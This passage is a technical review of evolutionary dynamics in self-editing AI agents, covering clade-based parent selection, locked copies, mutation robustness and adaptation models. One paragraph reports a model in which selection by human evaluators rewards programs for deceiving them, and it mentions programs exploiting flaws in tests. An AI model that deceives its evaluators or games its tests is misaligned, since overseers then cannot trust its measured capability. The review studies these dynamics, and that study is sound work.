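Hinton and Nowlan point out that some features of an environment are unpredictable and are better learned than fixed in the genes. Mayley likewise expects learning to increase when the environment changes and to decline as inherited solutions catch up.

Studies of mutation rates show a similar pattern. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports an experiment in which *E. coli* were bred to tolerate ethanol. Their mutation rates fell quickly while the ethanol concentration was constant. The original faults in the repair genes remained, so other mutations had presumably compensated for them. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a simulation by Earl and Deem in which proteins could evolve their rates of small mutations and larger rearrangements. The larger changes became dominant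 when the environment shifted faster or further.

When Clune and colleagues ran Avida with rewards that changed periodically, however, mutation rates still settled too low. In their simpler simulation, periodic change preserved a good mutation rate only when there was no wide fitness valley to cross. So a changing environment seems to preserve the capacity to change only if useful changes are easy to reach after each shift. By the same reasoning, an agent that keeps meeting new tasks should have more use for its improver than one that faces the same benchmark in every round, provided that its edits improve its performance before the search abandons its lineage.

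### Does a good score predict good descendants?

Most searches through self-editing agents use scores to decide which agents to develop further. The use of scores in *Darwin Godel Machine* assumes that a better coder is also a better improver. SICA, another coding agent that edits its own code, relies on scores even more heavily. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it makes the agent with the best benchmark results the next improver.

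Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested how well an agent's score predicts the success of its descendants. After each search ended, they recorded for every agent the best average score that any of its descendants had reached, excluding the agent's own score. They compared these results with the measure each search had used to judge its agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA judge an agent by its own score. Wang and colleagues' system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges it by its whole lineage, which biologists call a clade. The estimate is

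clade score = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes six of ten tests and its three children pass four, three and three. Its clade score is 16/40, or 0.40. Agent B passes only four tests, but its children pass six, six and eight, so its clade score is 24/40, or 0.60. A search that ranks agents only by their own scores would choose A over B as a parent, even though B has the higher clade score.

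The table shows the correlations with the descendants' best scores, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. Predictions based on more tests get more weight.

| What the search used | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Clade score, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

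Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. An agent's own score accounts for about 8% to 20% of the variation in its descendants' best scores, and the clade score accounts for 39% to 61%. Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade score to avoid predicting a result from itself.

The clade score's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. If every prediction counts equally, its correlation on SWE-bench drops to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444. Each method's figures also come from its own search, so the three rows describe different sets of agents. And an agent's own score is based on fewer tests than a whole clade's score, so it probably predicts less well partly because of measurement noise.

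Even a perfect prediction of descendants' scores wouldn't isolate the skill of self-improvement. Descendants inherit their ancestor's coding tools as well as its improver, so they may score well without inheriting a better improver. The correlations show that selecting on present score can pass over promising lineages, but not that it has ever removed self-improvement from a population of agents.

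### Searching by clade

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the clade score to choose parents, but adds randomness because a high score from a few tests may be luck. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that the clade's results make plausible, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so one of its agents is sometimes chosen even when the clade's score isn't the highest. As the budget runs out, the system narrows the ranges and concentrates on the clades that look best.

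The system also separates testing from reproduction. It gives out one test at a time, mostly to agents that have done well so far, rather than giving each new child a batch of tasks straight away. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests taken, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

Wang and colleagues compared the three searches on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Each search started with the same agent, which solved 40% of the tasks, and had a budget of 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5%, compared with 27.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and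 25.4% for SICA. It also needed much less computing time, partly because it ran tests and edits in parallel.

A longer search, which ran 8,000 tests using all 500 tasks in the benchmark, began with an agent that solved 53.2% and found one that solved 61.4%. The search chose this agent using the same tasks, which may have inflated its score. But the new agent also beat the starting agent, 40.1% to 34.8%, on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, so the gain was partly real. Wang and colleagues didn't run the other two searches at this scale. Their system also schedules tests differently from those two, so the comparison on 60 tasks doesn't show how much of its lead came from the clade score.

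Wang and colleagues also prove that a search given the exact value of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. A clade's value is the expected performance of its best agent at the end of the search. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every self-edit uses the same amount of it. A real search has only the results so far, so it can't measure the value of an improvement that no descendant has made yet.

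### How an archive protects weak scorers

In Avida, each new program replaces a random member of a full population, so a lineage that falls behind can vanish within 40 generations. In an archive, a lineage with a poor score can survive until its advantage appears. If a low-scoring version has a 5% chance of becoming the parent in each round, its chance of being used at least once in 40 rounds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. This is probably one reason the Darwin Gödel Machine lost most of its gains without an archive.

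An archive keeps a version from being deleted, but doesn't ensure that it is chosen as a parent. If the rule for choosing parents strongly favours high scores, a low-scoring version may stay in the archive for the whole search without producing a child. The clade score helps once a version has successful descendants, because their results count in its favour. Until a version's first child has been tested, though, the system has only the version's own results to go on, so it can't tell whether that version is a good improver.

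## When does a lineage that has stopped changing win?

All descendants of a locked copy are exact copies of it, so the lineage can't improve in design, but it also never produces a bad edit. A mathematical model of evolution among self-designing AI systems, published in April 2026, gives conditions under which locked copies become almost the whole population.

### A tree of designs

In the model, programs design their own successors, but people control how many successors each program gets, for example by giving it more or less computing power. The fitness of program n, written fₙ, is the number of descendants it leaves in the next generation. The design probability Qₘₙ is the chance that any one of those descendants has design m. If y(t) lists how many programs of each design exist in generation t, the next generation is

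y(t+1) = QF y(t) = A y(t)

F is a table with the fitness values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The evolution operator, A, combines reproduction and redesign in one step. If ten programs have a fitness of 2 and are equally likely to design B or C, the next generation contains, on average, ten of B and ten of C. The model uses only these averages.

In the model, a program's descendants form a tree that only branches outwards, whereas a later genetic mutation can often undo an earlier one. Even an exact copy has its own place in the tree, because it may design different successors.

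The known biological conditions under which selection raises a population's mean fitness needn't hold for programs that design their own successors. A program with fitness 4 might design only successors with fitness 2, and those might design only successors with fitness 1. Mean fitness then falls every generation, and selection can't prevent it because there are no better designs to select.

### Growth of a whole lineage

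A program's long-run success depends on its descendants as well as its own fitness. Let Zₙ(s) be the size of the lineage that one copy of program n has produced after s generations. The lineage exponent is the long-run growth factor per generation:

gₙ = limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s increases

If a lineage alternates between quadrupling and staying the same size, its exponent is 2, because it grows by a factor of 4 × 1 = 2² every two generations. Some lineages have no exponent because their average growth never settles. This happens, for example, when a lineage switches between doubling and staying the same size, and each phase is vastly longer than all the earlier ones combined. The model then uses separate upper and lower exponents.

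When two groups make up the whole population and both have exponents, the share of the group with the lower exponent falls to zero. A real search can't calculate an exponent, because the exponent depends on the lineage's entire future. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade score is a practical substitute based on the results so far.

A child's exponent can never be higher than its parent's. The child's descendants are also the parent's descendants, so the parent's lineage must grow at least as fast in the long run. The child's lineage starts one generation later and is only part of the parent's, but neither fact affects the long-run growth rate.

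Fitness can rise from parent to child even though the exponent can't. In one example, the first program has a fitness of 1, and every program has two equally likely children, one better and one worse. The difference between parent and child is 1/2 in the first generation and halves each generation after that. A line that always improves approaches a fitness of 2, so the first program's exponent is 2. A line that improves once and then gets worse reaches a program with a fitness of 1.25, which is fitter than the first program. But that program's descendants can never exceed 1.5, so its exponent is 1.5, and its lineage will shrink to a negligible share of the population.

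### What locking adds

One way to protect a good design is to require that every program have at least a fixed probability η (eta) of producing a descendant as fit as itself. An exact copy would meet this requirement. But the copy, like the original, may have mostly bad descendants, since the guarantee covers only a fraction η of them. With a fitness of 2 and η = 0.1, the guaranteed part of the lineage shrinks to a fifth of its size every generation.

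This condition therefore guarantees only a low minimum for average growth, η times the highest reachable fitness. Mean fitness can keep moving above and below that minimum. In one of the model's examples, setting η and the fitness of some side branches to 1/2 makes the mean alternate forever between 0.4 and 0.625, although the best programs have a fitness of 1.

The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy as fit as itself. If η-locking holds and reachable fitness has a finite upper limit, mean fitness approaches that limit.

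To illustrate the proof, suppose the limit is 2 and η is 0.1, and call all locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 the "elite".

1. Some program must have a fitness above 1.9, or the limit would be lower than 2. Once its locked copies exist, they multiply by more than 1.9 every generation.
2. The programs outside the elite can't multiply that fast among themselves. Those with a fitness of 1.9 or less have at most 1.9 descendants each. An unlocked program with a higher fitness has at most 2, but at least a tenth of them are locked copies that join the elite, which leaves at most 1.8.
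3. Elite programs produce only elite programs. The elite therefore outgrows everything else, and its share of the population approaches 100%.
4. The same argument works with 1.99 or 1.999 in place of 1.9, so the mean must approach 2.

Every member of the elite is locked, so the proof also shows that locked copies take over the population.

### How quickly locked copies take over

Suppose every program has already reached the ceiling of 2 and η is 0.1. Locked copies double every generation. Unlocked programs also have two descendants each, but a tenth of those are locked, so the unlocked group grows by a factor of 1.8. Its share of the population after t generations is 0.9^t.

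Suppose instead that there is no ceiling and each generation of unlocked programs is fitter than the last by a fixed percentage. A new locked copy starts as fit as its parent but falls further behind every generation. The table shows the unlocked share in each case, starting from a population with no locked copies.

| Fitness of unlocked programs | After 10 generations | After 22 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
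| Stays at the ceiling | 35% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Rises 1% per generation | 39% | 23% | 20% |
| Rises 20% per generation | 72% | 72% | 72% |

Even steady gains of 1% keep about a fifth of the population able to change, but the percentage must not shrink over time. If fitness rises by a fixed amount each generation, it grows without limit, yet each gain is a smaller percentage than the last. Copies locked against change eventually take over, because the gains become too small to make up for the tenth of descendants that become locked.

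When fitness has a ceiling, the lineages that keep changing find the best designs, and locked copies, which can no longer change, take over the population. The changing lineages can remain important long after they have become rare. In another of the model's examples, the programs in one changing line have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1. If η is 0.1, the largest group of locked copies comes from the 26th program in that line after 100 generations, and from the 92nd after 1,000. By generation 100, fewer than one program in a thousand can still change, but the changing line is still producing the copies that will dominate later.

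This depends on the model using averages, which can be a tiny fraction of a program. In a real population of 1,000 programs at the ceiling, the expected number of unlocked programs would drop below one after 66 generations. If the ceiling later rose, there might be no program left that could find the better designs.

### What the model leaves out

Locked copies take over partly because the model makes locking irreversible. Programs can move from the unlocked group to the locked one but never back, so at a ceiling the unlocked group can only lose members. The model also assumes, without explaining why, that every program makes locked copies at some minimum rate. In the autoconstructive systems described earlier, the designers instead banned exact copies.

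Locking stops changes between generations, but a locked program may still learn during its own life. For example, a locked repair agent could keep notes on the faults it finds, as long as its children start with the original notes file. Locked programs could remain useful as their job changes, although their descendants would have to relearn what their parents had learned.

The programs in the model also can't cooperate, merge their code or change how they design successors when the rest of the population changes. Each program's fitness is fixed, so a new rival or a new kind of task can't make an old design less fit.

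When fitness has no upper limit, mean fitness must reach arbitrarily high values at some points, but nobody has proved that it stays high. The mean can also keep rising while most programs in every generation are failures, if a few programs improve extremely fast and most of their other children have zero fitness.

High fitness isn't necessarily good for people either. In a version of the model where human evaluators decide which programs reproduce, fitness is a program's real capability plus its success at deceiving the evaluators. If capability can add up to 6 and deception up to 3, total fitness can approach 9 only if both approach their maximum. Selection with locked copies therefore favours deception as well as capability. This result assumes that programs inherit the two traits independently. If better deception reduced capability, the fittest program might not be the most deceptive.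 Automatic tests would remove the advantage of deceiving people, but programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

### Programs that switched off their own mutation

The model requires locked copies, but they can also appear without that rule. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) evolved tiny networks built like language models, each with 10,761 weights. Each network wrote a short program that copied the network's weights, changed a few of them at random and saved the result as a child. The program also contained a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Networks with better controllers were more likely to become parents.

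Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 networks at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, or about one change per child. Most of these populations died out because mutations broke the copying code faster than selection could remove the damage.

Twelve populations at this rate survived in a frozen state, with no weight changing for 20 generations. In all twelve, mutations had led the networks to write "#0" in the middle of the line that mutates the weights. In Python, a "#" turns the rest of a line into a comment, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. These networks took over because mutation never broke any of their children.

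This is the closest experiment to a test of the locking model, and it supports the claim that copies that no longer change can win. But the frozen populations inherited designs well short of the best possible. At every mutation rate, the working networks handled only 57–60% of the blocks correctly on average, compared with 50% at the start, and no population came close to a perfect score. In the mathematical model, some unlocked programs always remain to continue the search, but in a population of 100, the locked networks could replace all the others long before a good controller appeared.

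Banning exact copies didn't help. When Hintze gave zero fitness to every child identical to its parent, all 80 further populations died out. Some had too many harmful mutations, and others had too few children that differed from their parents. At the lowest mutation rate, only about 3% of children would have at least one changed weight, so a population of 100 would have about three possible parents in each generation.

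Limiting where mutations could occur worked much better. In another of Hintze's experiments, each parent wrote out a text that served as its genome, and the child was a new network trained on that text. The training code was designed to vary only the 64 letters that encoded the controller. One lineage's score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1.0 in 107 steps. A lineage can therefore protect its means of reproduction and still change in other ways.

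Even this lineage began to lose its ability to vary. At step 97, a mutation in the variation code left it unable to write three of the twelve letters the controller could use. Hintze selected only for the controller's score, so nothing protected the variation code that had produced the improvement.

### Survival of the flattest

A lineage can also withstand frequent mutation if most mutations do it no harm. In 2001, Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues tested this with digital organisms in Avida. According to Caltech, where some of the team worked, they evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the organisms that had evolved at the lower rate copied themselves at least one and a half times as fast as those that had evolved at the higher rate.

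The researchers then made the organisms in each of those 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster one won when mutations were rare, but the slower one won when the rate was high enough. The slower organisms were more robust, meaning a typical mutation harmed them less. Biologists call this result "survival of the flattest" because they picture the fast organisms on a high, narrow peak of fitness and the robust ones on a lower, flatter peak.

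A higher mutation rate can shift the advantage from a fast-copying program to a robust one. Suppose the fast program makes three copies of itself per generation and 80% of its mutations are fatal, while the robust program makes two copies and 20% of its mutations are fatal. The other mutations have no effect. With an average of 0.1 mutations per copy, the fast program leaves about 2.8 working copies and the robust one 2.0. With an average of one mutation per copy, the fast program leaves 1.3 and the robust one 1.6. The robust program leaves more working copies once the average exceeds about 0.68 mutations per copy.

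*Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* calls this switching point the critical mutation rate. Above it, a population can't stay on its fitter peak but can survive on a flatter one. Survival of the flattest is consistent with survival of the fittest. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that robustness is part of fitness, alongside the speed of copying, and can become the more important part when mutations are frequent.

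Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, found the same switch in two populations of a living virus. Population A grew faster under normal conditions and outcompeted population B. But B won when the researchers added more than about 30 micrograms per millilitre of 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. A second chemical also favoured B.

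The researchers checked B's robustness separately by growing 24 lines of each virus from very small samples, so that selection had little chance to remove harmful mutations. The A lines lost more fitness, and the estimated effect of a harmful mutation was about seven times as large in A as in B. B also carried about twice as many mutations as A in the sequenced parts of the genome, so unlike Hintze's frozen networks, it hadn't won by changing less.

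A population on a flat peak doesn't always win at a high mutation rate. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* compared simulated populations on steep and flat peaks whose overall replication rates were similar. The steep populations won every pairing except one, in which the mutation rate was very close to the highest that the steep population could survive.

Robustness might be an alternative to locking for self-editing agents. An agent with separate modules, for example, could try a new search tool without risking the code that edits files. It would lose fewer children to bad edits and could still improve. But the evidence from Avida and viruses concerns random mutations, and an improver might avoid many harmful edits without such robust code.

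### When the environment changes

Locked copies are at their greatest disadvantage when their design stops being the best one. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model what happens after such a change. Each individual chooses action a or b. In each generation, a is the right choice with probability p and b otherwise, and individuals who chose wrong leave no offspring. A lineage in which everyone chooses a would die out the first time b was right. The best strategy is to choose a with probability f = p, so that some members survive in either case.

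If f differs from p, the lineage loses this much average logarithmic growth per generation:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p suddenly rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A lineage with f fixed at 0.5 now loses about 0.37 in log growth per generation, so its typical growth factor is 31% below the best possible. If one individual in a million already has f = 0.9, its lineage will typically take about 38 generations to catch up with the old majority. If only one in a trillion has it, catching up will take about 75. Lo and Zhao prove that a population of fixed lineages can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best-suited individuals are rare enough. If every locked copy has f = 0.5, the population can't adapt at all.

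Lineages that learn and pass on what they learned can change f themselves, so they don't depend on a suitable individual already existing. Lo and Zhao also consider agents that produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, these agents adapt fastest.

Repeated changes in the environment may protect a lineage's ability to change. Avida experiments in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* support this idea, but earlier ones by Clune and colleagues do not.

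Changing quickly is useful only if the agents' own tests measure the right thing. Lo and Zhao show that with a wrong target, testing more variants only makes agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner. If p is 0.9 but the agents' test selects for f = 0.6, they will settle at 0.6 and lose about 0.23 per generation, while their measured performance keeps improving. A locked lineage with f = 0.8 loses only about 0.04. Its typical growth factor is about 21% higher, so it will eventually outnumber the agents that are still trying to improve.
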